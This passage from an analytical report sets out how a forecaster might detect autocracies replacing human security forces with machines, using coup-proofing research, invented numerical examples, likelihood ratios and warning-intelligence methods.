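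On this account, privileges should shrink when a ruler needs soldiers less. Svolik expects this after a transition to democracy, because an elected government has less internal opposition to fight. Machines that do soldiers' work could have a similar effect in a country that remains authoritarian.

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that a strong enemy can make a general more loyal, because he would inherit the ruler's enemies if he seized power. They think the usual account overlooks this. A forecaster can use their model to work out how machines might change what a ruler must pay to keep a general loyal.

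Let *b* be what the general gets from the existing order, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1 and death or prison is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that a coup succeeds, *q* the chance that his troops defeat a threat from outside the government, such as an uprising, and *c* the cost to him of attempting a coup. A loyal general keeps *b* only if he defeats the threat, so loyalty is worth *qb* on average. A coup is worth *pq − c*, because he has to beat first the ruler and then the threat. He stays loyal if *qb* is at least *pq − c*, or, dividing by *q*:

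*b* ≥ *p − c/q*

If commanders are equally competent, each side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. Suppose the general's troops are three times as strong as the ruler's own defences and exactly as strong as the uprising, and *c* is 0.2. Then *p* is 0.75, *q* is 0.5, and the ruler must pay at least 0.35 to keep the general loyal.

The ruler now buys tear-gas drones, which make the uprising only a third as strong as the troops. This raises *q* to 0.75 and the price of loyalty to 0.48, because the general would have less to fear from the crowd after taking over. If the ruler also buys machines that can fight soldiers, and these triple his own defences, *p* falls to 0.5 and the price drops to 0.23.

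The calculation suggests that machines that can only control crowds may make soldiers more expensive, while machines that can also stop a coup make them cheaper. The numbers are invented, and McMahon and Slantchev were not writing about machines.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that rulers can manage the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him, unless the military knows more than the ruler about the threats the regime faces. Soldiers who work beside the machines may likewise know better than the ruler how often the machines fail. A ruler who believes his suppliers' claims about reliability could cut soldiers' rewards too early.

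### Rival forces

Long before automation, rulers had ways to limit the pay and privileges they gave security forces in return for loyalty. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) found that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used the same five measures to prevent coups. Each regime gave critical posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to it, built an armed force parallel to the regular army, and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another. Each also trained its regular officers well, partly because skilled officers understand how risky a coup is, and funded all these measures. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in 1970, was still president when Quinlivan wrote.

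Quinlivan compares overlapping security agencies to a market with several sellers and one demanding buyer, the regime. Relying on a single agency is dangerous for the regime. In 1973, Iraq's only security chief nearly overthrew the government despite poor organisation and little political support.

The group bound to a ruler by special loyalties is usually too small to staff his security forces, but machines could remove that limit. Quinlivan estimates that keeping order by force can take 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 13.9 per cent of Iraq's population. If a trusted group had the same age structure and every man of that age served, it would still have to be about 14 per cent of the population to supply enough personnel. If machines cut the number needed by 98 per cent, as in the invented city, a group of about 0.3 per cent would be enough. The Saudi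 royal family was about 0.2 per cent of its country's population, so a ruler with a family that large could get by with rewarding few people beyond his relatives.

However, setting up a rival force can provoke a coup attempt. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the army with other forces, mainly because some soldiers then have reason to resist. But such rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she attributes some of these attempts to resentment and anger within the armed forces.

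### Three patterns in rewards

A ruler who no longer needs ordinary enforcers will probably cut their rewards, because he gains little by paying for loyalty he doesn't need. A ruler who is still replacing them may raise their rewards to keep them quiet, because they can still hurt him and now have a reason to. In both cases, rewards will probably shift from the many to the few who control the machines.

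The invented city, where 85 people could replace 5,000 riot officers, shows how these patterns might combine. The table gives yearly rewards per person, including benefits.

| | Before the machines | During replacement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 5,000 riot officers | $6,000 | $7,500 | $4,000 |
| Each of 85 machine staff | None employed | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $30 million | $42.6 million | $25.1 million |
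| Machine staff's rewards relative to an officer's | – | 8 times | 15 times |

The gap between the two groups is a better guide than the total, because it widens throughout. The total rises by 42 per cent, which on its own would suggest that the ruler was becoming more dependent on his enforcers. Since engineers earn more than police officers in most countries, the gap suggests patronage only if the machine staff also earn much more than civilian engineers, or receive things no civilian employer offers, such as immunity from prosecution.

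Cuts to pay and privileges may also come long after the ruler could safely make them, or never. Veitch argues that a machine can only simulate loyalty, and expects authoritarian governments to discover that autonomous systems make them less secure. A ruler who shared this worry might keep paying human guards as insurance against his own machines. Generous pay is therefore weak evidence that a country has not reached level 3.

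### When enforcers see replacement coming

The most dangerous time for the ruler begins when enforcers expect machines to replace them and ends when the enforcers can no longer prevent it. Suppose an officer receives rewards worth 10 a year and expects them to fall to 2 once the machines are ready in three years. Over ten years he would get 44 instead of 100. To make up the difference before the machines arrive, the ruler would have to pay him almost 29 a year.

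Promising to keep paying 10 a year for the whole ten years would be cheaper for the ruler, but the officer has little reason to believe the promise. Once the machines can do the officer's work and protect the ruler from him, nobody can make the ruler keep his word.

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni similarly argue that soldiers may overthrow a new democracy because it no longer needs a well-paid army for repression and can't credibly promise to leave the army alone. McMahon and Slantchev reply that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup gives it good reason to keep wages high. This reply is strong if the government's only alternative is to have no soldiers, but much weaker if it can replace them with machines that can defeat a coup, because the threat that made the promise credible then disappears. We should expect soldiers who understand this to act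 while they still can.

Some rulers may be able to make more credible promises. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion last because the leader and his commanders trust the deals they make after years of fighting together. That trust might not extend to ordinary soldiers, who have the most to lose from automation. Other rulers could give benefits that are harder to take back, such as ownership of a flat or a lump-sum pension. If a government suddenly replaced monthly privileges with lump sums while ordering armed machines, a forecaster should suspect that it was buying off people it meant to replace.

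Enforcers could also resist by shirking, which is probably more likely than a coup because it requires no conspiracy. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact. An officer who expects to lose his position under the current ruler but keep it under the next has good reason to stay in barracks when crowds gather.

De Bruin's finding about new forces is the closest evidence that such an interval exists, but it concerns human rivals, whose commanders compete with the army for money and status. A small drone unit may provoke less resentment than a new presidential guard, but a fleet that threatened most riot police jobs might provoke more. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) draws on research suggesting that timing is essential to the success of coup-proofing. A ruler might therefore do best to bring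 in machines just after a failed coup, when the most likely plotters are in prison.

Raising enforcers' pay while they are still needed also makes replacing them more attractive. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18, running one day and night for a year costs about $158,000. Covering a post around the clock takes about five people, so the robot would be cheaper only if each officer cost more than about $31,500 a year. At $1 an hour, the threshold would be about $1,750, which is less than police officers cost in most countries. Robots can't yet do all of an officer's work, but each pay rise would increase what the ruler could save once they can.

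### What to measure

A forecaster needs to follow several kinds of reward, because official pay is the easiest to find but often the least informative. Syria in the 1990s had less money than Iraq or Saudi Arabia, so its government rewarded key supporters in other ways. Quinlivan describes how it controlled valuable import licences and tolerated smuggling from Lebanon that benefited security officials. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a formal model of rulers and their security agencies, likewise treats political influence and corruption as ways for agents to increase their rewards.

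| Reward | Where to look | Common trap |
|---|---|---|
| Pay relative to civilian wages | Budgets, pay scales, job advertisements | Bonuses that appear in no pay scale |
| Pensions | Pension laws, official gazettes | New rules may affect only future recruits |
| Housing | Building tenders, reports of evictions | A unit may simply have moved |
| Business holdings | Company registers, import licences, sanctions lists | Relatives and front companies hold the assets |
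| Promotions | Gazettes, official photographs, obituaries | A purge opens posts for loyal outsiders |
| Impunity | Amnesty laws, trials, human rights reports | One show trial may change little |
| Gap between ordinary and technical units | Job advertisements, bonus decrees, suppliers' contracts | Scarce skills cost more everywhere |

Changes in security forces' pay need to be adjusted for inflation and compared with changes in other public salaries. If officers' pay rises by 20 per cent while prices rise by 40 per cent, their real pay falls by about 14 per cent. If teachers' real pay has fallen just as much, the government is probably short of money and has made no special decision about its enforcers. A cut is stronger evidence that the government needs its enforcers less when police pay falls relative to teachers' pay in a year when the government has money to spend.

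Some of the people who control the machines may not work for the government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that staff at the companies that build an automated military could use it to seize power. A ruler aware of this would want to reward them too, so a forecaster should also check these companies' contracts and their directors' other business interests.

Systematic data on pay and privileges are scarce. For her book on preventing coups, De Bruin assembled a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. It can help a forecaster identify which of a ruler's forces rival one another, but it doesn't show what each one earns. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI publishes military spending for most countries, but its totals combine spending on wages and weapons. There seems to be no comparable public dataset of security forces' pensions, housing or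 businesses. For most countries, a forecaster will have to build a series from budgets, gazettes and local news, and should start with two or three units whose rewards are relatively visible.

### Two false alarms

In Syria in the early 1980s, the Defense Companies were a privileged force under Rifaat al-Asad, the president's brother. With four brigades, they were the largest force in Damascus, and they were among the first to receive new tanks. In late 1983 the president, Hafez al-Asad, fell seriously ill and began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. He brought other units into the capital, and the two sides were in a standoff for more than a month in early 1984. Rifaat backed down after the brothers met, and he later went into exile in Geneva.

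Hafez then reduced the Defense Companies. According to Quinlivan, their core became a regular army division and their pay fell to the regular army's level. Some reservists went home, while others, probably reliable members of the president's Alawite sect, moved to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard.

Hafez al-Assad cut the pay and size of the Defense Companies, a large force, while a trusted minority of its men moved to more favoured units. He had stopped relying on one group of armed men and relied more on others, and no machine had taken over any work. The cuts would have alarmed a forecaster looking for signs of automation. The forecaster could have avoided misreading them by adding up rewards across all the forces in Damascus and checking who now did the Defense Companies' job.

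Mali under President Amadou Toumani Touré is a less clear case because what soldiers received was disputed. In 2012, soldiers fighting a rebellion in the north complained that the government was not committed to the war. Touré denied giving the army too few resources. The complaints led to a mutiny at an army base, and Powell (2017) recounts that a coup arose spontaneously while Touré was trying to calm the mutiny. The coup's leaders accused him of coup-proofing.

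Touré was fighting a war and had no substitute for his soldiers, so even if he treated them as poorly as they said, a forecaster would have been wrong to conclude that he no longer needed them. Powell notes that many leaders have kept power while parts of their countries remained at war. A ruler may neglect the army because he fears it more than he fears distant rebels, so neglect is not evidence that he could do without enforcers in the capital. Tunisia's Ben Ali kept his army weak out of fear, but still had to call on it when the uprising overwhelmed his police.

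A ruler's long tenure can produce a subtler false alarm. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that the longer a leader stays in power, the fewer total benefits he provides and the larger the share that consists of private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption. This looks a little like rewards moving from the many to the few, so a forecaster should compare a ruler of twenty years with other long-serving rulers.

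A lasting cut for ordinary enforcers is therefore weak evidence by itself. If it occurred in 30 per cent of the countries heading for level 3 and 15 per cent of the others, its likelihood ratio would be 2. The evidence would be much stronger if the government had money to spend, the cut covered every ordinary force, and rewards rose sharply for people who ran armed machines. If this combination occurred in 15 per cent of the countries heading for level 3 and 1.5 per cent of the others, the ratio would be 10. These percentages are guesses.

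### Has any government cut rewards because of machines?

No government or independent investigator appears to have attributed a documented cut in security forces' pay or privileges to automation. Beraja and colleagues linked facial recognition to a drop in the number of police recruits in China, not in their pay or privileges.

NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities say the robots are meant to assist officers rather than replace them. In Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026), a traffic officer in Hangzhou says the city's 15 robots have greatly reduced his colleagues' workload. Each can work eight or nine hours a day, so together they cover about 16 eight-hour shifts. Even if they replaced an officer on every shift, the effect would be too small to show up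 in a large city's police pay.

The official description is probably accurate for machines that direct traffic. But a government that planned to replace its riot police would have good reason to give the same description, because announcing the plan would start the dangerous interval early. The government may therefore attribute the first cut caused by machines to something else, such as a pension reform or a merger of units. A forecaster who sees such a cut should check whether the affected officers did work that the new machines can do, and whether the machines' operators were exempt.

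## Sorting early signs from late ones and combining them

If a government cut its riot officers' pay because machines had taken over their work, outsiders would have a clear sign, but it would come too late for them to do much. A plan to buy the machines might have appeared ten years earlier, when legislators or suppliers could still have stopped the purchase, though most such plans are never carried out. A forecaster combining the two signs into a single probability needs to know roughly how early each one appears and how much it should change the estimate.

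Intelligence services faced a similar problem in the Cold War. From about 1948, American analysts drew up lists of things the Soviet Union would probably do before it went to war. This work is known as warning intelligence. Grabo (2002), who did it for three decades, says in *Anticipating Surprise* that ticking items off a list has never produced a warning. Analysts can use the list to see what to look for, but they still have to judge what the items mean together.

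### A ranking of the signs

The table covers the signs most useful for forecasting level 3, the point at which machines could do most of the work of clearing crowds and holding ground in the largest city. A country is "heading for level 3" if it will get there within ten years. Lead times start when outsiders can first see the sign, so they already allow for the delay in the last column. All the figures are estimates based on judgement.

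| Sign | Lead time | Likelihood ratio | Main false alarm | How soon outsiders see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for clearing crowds with machines, with a budget and an office in charge | 5 to 10 years | 3 | The government never buys the machines | Days to months |
| Rules that let machines use force on crowds | 3 to 8 years | 2 | The police want them for armed sieges | At once for a statute, perhaps never for a secret order |
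| Exercise with ten or more machines per operator against a resisting crowd | 2 to 5 years | 10 | The people playing the crowd resist too little | Months, if ever |
| Tear-gas drones alongside riot police | 1 to 5 years | 2 | The drones only add to what officers do | Hours to days |
| Machines clear large protests with no riot police, more than once | 0 to 2 years | 20 or more | Officers wait out of sight | Hours, or months in a blackout |
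| Fewer enforcers and more machines | From 1 year before to 3 years after | 1.6 | Budget cuts or an ageing force | 1 to 2 years |
| Lasting cut in ordinary enforcers' rewards | Up to 5 years after, or never | 2 | The government is short of money | 1 to 3 years |

Single research papers and general robotics plans are left out because they are too remote from the event. Grabo's example is a programme to build large numbers of submarines, which may start so long before a war that its relevance is questionable.

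### Why the dangerous steps come last

The order of the signs depends on what a ruler would lose if the machines failed. He risks almost nothing by publishing a plan and little more by changing the rules. If he sends machines to clear a protest and they fail, he can still call out the riot police, but if he has already dismissed the police or cut their pay, he may lose power. A cautious ruler will therefore wait to do either until he has seen the machines work.

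This also explains why the early signs are weak, since many governments can afford a cheap step they will never follow up. Grabo similarly argues that states don't ordinarily pay for a great build-up of military forces unless they expect to use it, and that such a build-up is often the most important single indication of what a state intends.

Staffing ratios under resistance are an early sign because they limit everything that follows. If each operator can run only two machines in a hostile crowd, the force will need too many operators to reach level 3, however few it plans to use. Engineers have to solve this problem before commanders can rely on a small staff, and outsiders might learn from an exercise that it has been solved.

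Clearing protests with machines alone falls between the early and late signs, and is probably the best compromise between strong evidence and early warning. It still leaves some time, because clearing a square for an evening is easier than holding a capital for thirty days. Before police could do the latter, they would have to solve the problems of batteries, reloading and repairs, which might take a year or two.

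The number of officers falls later because a ruler has good reason to keep them in reserve while the machines are new. Their rewards fall last because they could still hurt him while they wait to be replaced. The people who run the machines may get large rewards years earlier, since he needs their loyalty from the start. A forecaster who tracks pay should therefore look first for sudden increases in a small technical unit.

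A sign's lead time also affects how much it should change the estimate for a given date. A plan published in 2026 with a usual lead time of five to ten years should raise the estimate for 2036 by more than the estimate for 2031. It would be a mistake, probably a common one, to apply the plan's full ratio to the 2031 estimate.

### The case against this order

Analysts once sorted the signs on their lists into long-range, intermediate-range and short-range. According to Grabo, experience showed that this was of doubtful use and could even be dangerous. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, so a step that normally comes just before an attack came more than three months ahead. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army completed all its preparations in a few days.

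A frightened ruler could compress the steps in the same way by buying a system that another country had already tested, authorising it by decree and sending it out within a month. He still couldn't use machines he didn't have, so the order of causes would mostly hold, but with shorter lead times. The table is therefore better for deciding what to look for next than for predicting when the event will happen. A late sign also counts in full when no early one came before it. If machines clear a square on their own in a country with no known plan for this, the plan was probably secret.

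Software is a bigger problem. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that military institutions are used to writing rules for a weapon, buying it and maintaining it, but a software update could greatly expand what the same weapon can do a week later. In the invented city, an update that let each operator run ten drones against a resisting crowd instead of two would cut the number of people needed from 325 to 85. That is well below the limit of 250, so the city could reach level 3 overnight without a new plan, law or purchase.

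A forecaster can partly guard against this by asking what each fleet could do with the best software in use anywhere. If a country has enough armed drones, reloading stations and a private radio network, and lacks only software, the forecaster should record its lead time as months. Most countries are far from that position. A software update can't add weapons, such as a tear-gas launcher, to a camera drone, so the fleets to worry about are those that are already armed.

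A ruler with new software would also be relying on something untested, so he would probably want a trial first, which outsiders might notice. But he might skip the trial if an uprising had already begun and his officers were staying at home.

### From a sign to a probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks a country has a 2 per cent chance of being on course for level 3, and then its government publishes a plan for clearing crowds with machines. If, as before, 60 per cent of countries heading for level 3 would publish such a plan, compared with 20 per cent of other countries, the odds triple from 2:98 to 6:98, which is a probability of about 6 per cent.

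Later, the police hold an exercise in which each operator manages ten or more machines against a resisting crowd. The chance of seeing such an exercise is 20 per cent if human enforcers are ceasing to be necessary and 2 per cent if they are not. This multiplies the odds by 10, to 60 to 98, which is a probability of about 38 per cent.

That second step is correct only if, within each group of countries, having a plan doesn't make such an exercise more likely. That condition is unlikely to hold, since a police force with a plan and a budget will naturally hold exercises. Suppose 10,000 countries all start with the same 2 per cent chance.

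| | Heading for level 3 | Not heading for it | Share heading for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Those with a plan | 120 | 1,960 | 6% |
| Those with a plan and the exercise, if the two are unrelated | 24 | 39 | 38% |
| Those with a plan and the exercise, if plans lead to exercises | 36 | 147 | 20% |

In the last row, 30 per cent of the countries that have a plan and are heading for level 3 complete the exercise, compared with 7.5 per cent of those that have a plan but are not heading there. Once the forecaster knows about the plan, the exercise has a ratio of only 4 and raises the probability to about 20 per cent instead of 38. The ratio is lower because the plan had already made the exercise more likely.

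The error grows with every sign. A country might show five signs from the table: the plan, the rules, the exercise, tear-gas drones alongside riot police, and a shrinking force with more machines. Multiplying all five ratios gives 192, which would take the forecaster from 2 per cent to 80 per cent, although no machine there had ever cleared a crowd by itself. If the last four signs have ratios of only 1.2, 4, 1.3 and 1.1 once he accounts for the earlier ones, the result is about 30 per cent, which is still alarming but would justify a different response.

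### Finding signs with a shared cause

A forecaster can avoid double-counting by asking how surprising each new sign would be to someone who already knew the others. For example, a riot can lead a government to order drones, write rules for them, train pilots and raise police pay within a year. Treating these as four independent signs would overstate the evidence, because they mostly reflect the same riot.

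Dates can help show whether several signs share a cause. Grabo recommends a chronology that lists every unusual event by the date it happened rather than the date the news arrived. This may reveal that seemingly unconnected events began together. If a contract for a private radio network, an advertisement for fleet supervisors and a change in the rules on force all date from the same spring, they probably come from one decision. The forecaster should then be more confident that the decision was real, but should not multiply the three full likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent.

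The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the example, 40 per cent of the countries heading for level 3 publish no plan, against 80 per cent of the others, so finding no plan has a likelihood ratio of one half and should lower the estimate from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. If forecasters update only when a sign appears, their estimates will drift upwards over time, because they never take account of the months without one.

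### Estimating ratios without a past case

No state is known to have reached level 3, so nobody can check how often any sign came before it. Grabo says that analysts build their lists of indicators from logic and long precedent, from a state's known doctrine, and from its behaviour in a recent crisis. She considers the last especially valuable because theory can't replace watching what a state does, but there is no such behaviour to draw on for level 3.

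The record limits the starting estimate a little. About 195 countries over ten years make 1,950 country-years without a known case. By a statistical rule of thumb, the highest plausible yearly chance for any one country is 3 divided by that number, or about 0.15 per cent, which is 1.5 per cent over a decade. A forecaster who uses a prior of 2 per cent is therefore assuming that the country is likelier than most to reach level 3, or that the coming decade will differ from the last. Both assumptions are reasonable for a rich autocracy that makes its own drones, but using that prior for every country means predicting about four cases in ten years.

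Data can also provide the denominator of each likelihood ratio, which is the share of countries not heading for level 3 that show the sign. Since almost no country is likely to be heading for level 3, the share of all countries that show the sign is a fair estimate. If a tenth of the countries not heading for level 3 show a sign, its ratio can be no more than 10, even if the sign always comes before level 3.

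The same check casts doubt on the table's ratio of 2 for tear-gas drones, which is based on the assumption that a quarter of the countries not heading for level 3 would use them at protests within five years. So far, reporters have documented such use in at least three countries, or under 2 per cent of the total. The ratio should be well above 2 if the drones don't spread much further, but it should fall towards 1 if they become as common as water cannon. A forecaster can count the countries using them each year and adjust the ratio.

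For the other half, the forecaster has only judgement and similar cases. Past deployments, such as the spread of tear-gas drones in Israel and India, are a rough guide to the time between steps. Cases where rulers replaced one human force with another can suggest what happens to the pay of the force that was replaced. Robotaxis show how the need for staff jumps in an emergency.

None of these cases can show whether a fleet would hold a capital for thirty days while nine in ten enforcers stayed at home. The replacement forces were also made up of people who could refuse, so their rulers still depended on human cooperation. Using these cases to infer how a ruler would behave without that dependence would be especially risky.

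Honest estimates will therefore be wide. If the plan's ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5 and the exercise's ratio from 3 to 20, together they would raise a prior of 2 per cent to between 8 and 67 per cent, before allowing for any overlap. A forecaster should publish that range with the central figure and state which ratio contributes most to it, because that ratio would be the most useful one to debate with a colleague.

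Forecasters can test their skill on nearer events, such as whether Tirana's police will use tear-gas drones again within six months. A good record is encouraging, but it doesn't validate the ratios that link those events to level 3. For questions whose answers nobody can check in time, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards top forecasters for predicting each other's judgements. This can expose a forecaster whose ratios are far from everyone else's, but it would not expose a mistake that everyone shares.

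### Choosing questions worth asking

The main question may take years to resolve, so a forecaster needs related questions that resolve sooner, and the popular ones are often uninformative. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find better ones, using the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers asked 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters for their probability of extinction, for earlier events that would change it, and for the new probability if each event happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of those events in which each branch shows how much one event changes the chance of the next.

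The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight skilled forecasters to judge them by value of information, meaning how much learning the answer would change someone's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

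The comparison is a little unfair, because people follow a question for many reasons besides its value as an indicator. There were also only eight judges, who spent no more than a minute on each forecast. Even the best question would have removed only about 6 per cent of their uncertainty. Still, the method requires people to say in advance what would change their minds, which is what a forecaster of level 3 most needs to do.

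A weaker sign can have as much value of information as a stronger one, or more, if it is likelier to appear. Suppose that 20 per cent of the countries heading for level 3, and 1 per cent of the others, would clear a large protest with machines alone. Seeing a country do so would raise the estimate that it is heading for level 3 from a prior of 2 per cent to 29 per cent. But the chance of seeing it is only 1.4 per cent, so the average change, counting both possible answers, is about 0.7 percentage points. The plan would raise the estimate only to 6 per cent, but it is much likelier to appear, and its absence is also informative. Its average change is about 1.6 points. Measured by the share of uncertainty removed, the two signs are about equal, at around 8 per cent each. A forecaster should therefore ask about both.

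One of the Institute's questions is closely related to repression without enforcers. It would resolve Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any of several things on a large scale, such as stopping at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for three months. The skilled forecasters rated it the second most informative of the questions the study compared. It would capture the remote enforcement that Weber expects in China, which questions about drones and crowds would miss. It would be a weaker indicator of level 3, because a ruler can't clear a crowd from a square by freezing bank accounts.

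A short tree for one country might start with whether its police will hold an exercise without riot officers by the end of 2028. The forecaster gives that a 10 per cent chance. He gives level 3 a 15 per cent chance if the exercise takes place and a 1 per cent chance if it does not. Together these imply a 2.4 per cent chance of level 3 (a tenth of 15 plus nine tenths of 1). If he said 2 per cent when asked directly, he has to change at least one of his numbers. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus invites the public to forecast such pairs for the Institute's most informative questions.

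Trees can also show why two forecasters disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes comparing which earlier events matter most to each forecaster, and suggests having one put his own probabilities into the other's tree. Someone who shares Pei's view of China might find that he and a follower of Weber agree about what police robots will be able to do by 2030, and disagree only about whether the Party would trust the engineers.

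### What a question's wording decides

A forecast is evidence only about the event its wording describes, but people tend to remember the general topic instead. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 124 people forecast the question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, and their combined estimate stood at 38 per cent after it closed. The question resolved No in January 2025, according to *What happens when war gets automated?* by Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation. Founders Pledge calls the result close because of what drones were already doing in Ukraine.

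In June 2026, a Ukrainian drone developer claimed that machines had already killed people without human oversight. He said that in about mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account, and he works in the industry that sells such weapons.

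If the claim is true, the No could still have been correct, because an assassination usually means killing a chosen person and these drones attacked whoever was there. But anyone who took the No as evidence that fully autonomous killing had not yet happened would have been wrong. A Yes would have been just as misleading about repression, because a ruler who can replace an assassin with a drone still needs riot police.

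The single No is also weak evidence about the forecasters' accuracy. If they were well calibrated, events they gave a 38 per cent chance would still fail to happen 62 per cent of the time.

Other questions about autonomous weapons differ in equally important ways. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) depended on an official statement. A question about Ukraine with that wording would still be at No even if every detail of the developer's story were true. Another Metaculus question asked whether "slaughterbots" would kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. The forecasters' estimate has stood at 80 per cent, and Founders Pledge gives it as 75 per cent. Haiti's police drone campaign has killed many times 50 people, and those deaths would count if the word covered any armed drone, but not if it covered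 only machines that choose their own victims, because pilots steer the drones.

The Ukrainian claim took two years to emerge, so the level 3 question might also be judged too early. Its judges decide a year after the closing date, when evidence about a secret exercise might not yet be available. Waiting three years would catch more cases but make the question less useful for scoring. A reasonable compromise is to score the question after one year and check the answer again after three.

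No single wording can avoid all these problems, so it helps to ask several narrow questions about the same country. Founders Pledge describes how the forecasting platform Foretell broke down the vague prospect of rising tension between the United States and China into forecasts of trade, visas, public opinion and incursions into allied airspace. For repression, the questions might cover orders for crowd-control drones, the number of officers at the next large march, and vacancies in riot units. Nobody has tested this approach extensively, but if most of the narrow forecasts move the same way, one badly worded question will matter less.

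### Concealment

Grabo assumes that an adversary will usually try to hide its preparations, or at least deceive others about part of them. In 1962, the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, along with missile regiments and their equipment. The West did not hear even a rumour of the movement inside the Soviet Union. American analysts noticed something unusual only because the force had to travel by ship.

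A country that imports machines for repression also leaves traces with the exporter, the shipping company and the supplier's other customers, which it doesn't control. China would leave far fewer, since it makes its own drones and robots. Forecasters should therefore expect more advance warning about importers, and be suspicious when they find little evidence about a country with its own industry.

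Good access can also create false confidence. When East Germany closed the border inside Berlin on 13 August 1961, Western intelligence had better sources there than anywhere else in the communist world. The evidence had pointed to a milder measure than closing the border, and analysts expected any harsher plan to leak. Forecasters could make the same mistake about a capital full of foreign journalists if the police rehearse at a base elsewhere.

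The absence of a sign should count for less where governments can conceal it. If outsiders would discover 80 per cent of plans in an open country, finding none there lowers a 2 per cent estimate to about 1.2 per cent. If they would discover only 10 per cent in a closed country, finding none lowers the same estimate to 1.9 per cent. A government that stops publishing something it used to publish deserves a separate entry. Its likelihood ratio should be low, perhaps 1.5, because officials may only be embarrassed by waste.

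Autonomous machines could make concealment easier. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone working without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. A crackdown by such machines would still leave injured people and wreckage, but might leave no record of who was in control, and level 3 depends on that record.

### Staged displays

A ruler may also want to exaggerate how many machines he has. Protesters may stay at home if they think the machines can clear the square, and officers may decide that refusing orders is pointless if they think the machines can replace them. Rulers who still depend on enforcers and doubt their loyalty have the most to gain from this bluff. A parade of armed robot dogs could therefore come from a government heading for level 3 or from one nowhere near it, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

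The same ruler has a reason to understate the machines' abilities, to avoid alarming the officers they might replace. He would probably like the crowd to overestimate the machines and the police to underestimate them, but both groups see the same news coverage. A government that praises its robots' power abroad while assuring its own officers that nobody will be replaced may be trying to manage both impressions, or it may just be trying to sell robots.

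The best defence against both kinds of deception is to give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Almost any government can stage a ten-minute film, but it is much harder to fake three years of repair contracts, a second order from a police force that has used the first batch, or hospital records of injuries from a protest where witnesses saw no officers. After a display, the forecaster can record what was missing from it, such as bad weather, people who fought back, or any view of the control room.

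### When to review the estimate

New items should go into the chronology every month, each with the date of the event and the date when outsiders learned of it. The Ukrainian test, for instance, belongs under mid-2024 with a reporting date of June 2026. Over time, the gaps between the two dates will show how late news from each country usually arrives. If news from a country arrives two years late on average, a step that its government takes two years before reaching level 3 gives outsiders no warning.

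A new probability every three months is probably enough in quiet times. It should change only because of new events, new information about old ones, or signs that failed to appear when they were due. Some events call for a review within days:

- machines clear a protest with no riot police nearby
- a supplier releases software that lets one operator control many more armed machines
- a government cuts off communications during unrest
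- a police force orders enough armed machines to cover the largest city

Once a year, the forecaster should review the ratios, preferably with a colleague who disagrees with them. The review should include counting how many countries now show each sign, dropping signs that have become common, and checking for bias. Grabo knew analysts who thought an attack unlikely and then played down, or failed to report, evidence of a build-up. A forecaster who has published a low number for five years will be tempted to do the same, so the colleague should read the chronology before seeing the number.

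Years of correct forecasts will prove little, because an analyst who reports calm every week is usually right even without any current information. Grabo reckoned that things are normal about 95 per cent of the time. Each review should therefore record which signs an outsider would have seen if those signs had been present. If an outsider would have seen none of them in a given country, the estimate for that country is still only the starting guess.

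If a country does reach level 3, the forecast should be graded by degree rather than as a pass or a fail. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings can have many outcomes between full success and complete failure. Someone who gave a country a 30 per cent chance of reaching level 3 three years ahead, but expected robots instead of drones, would have given its opposition a useful warning. Someone who reached 95 per cent only a week beforehand would have a better final score, but the warning would have come too late to help anyone.

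The old chronologies are worth keeping even when nothing came of them. Grabo recalls that for ten years hardly anyone wanted the studies of the Soviet reaction to the Hungarian revolt of 1956. Interest picked up in the summer of 1968, as Soviet troops waited on the Czechoslovak border.
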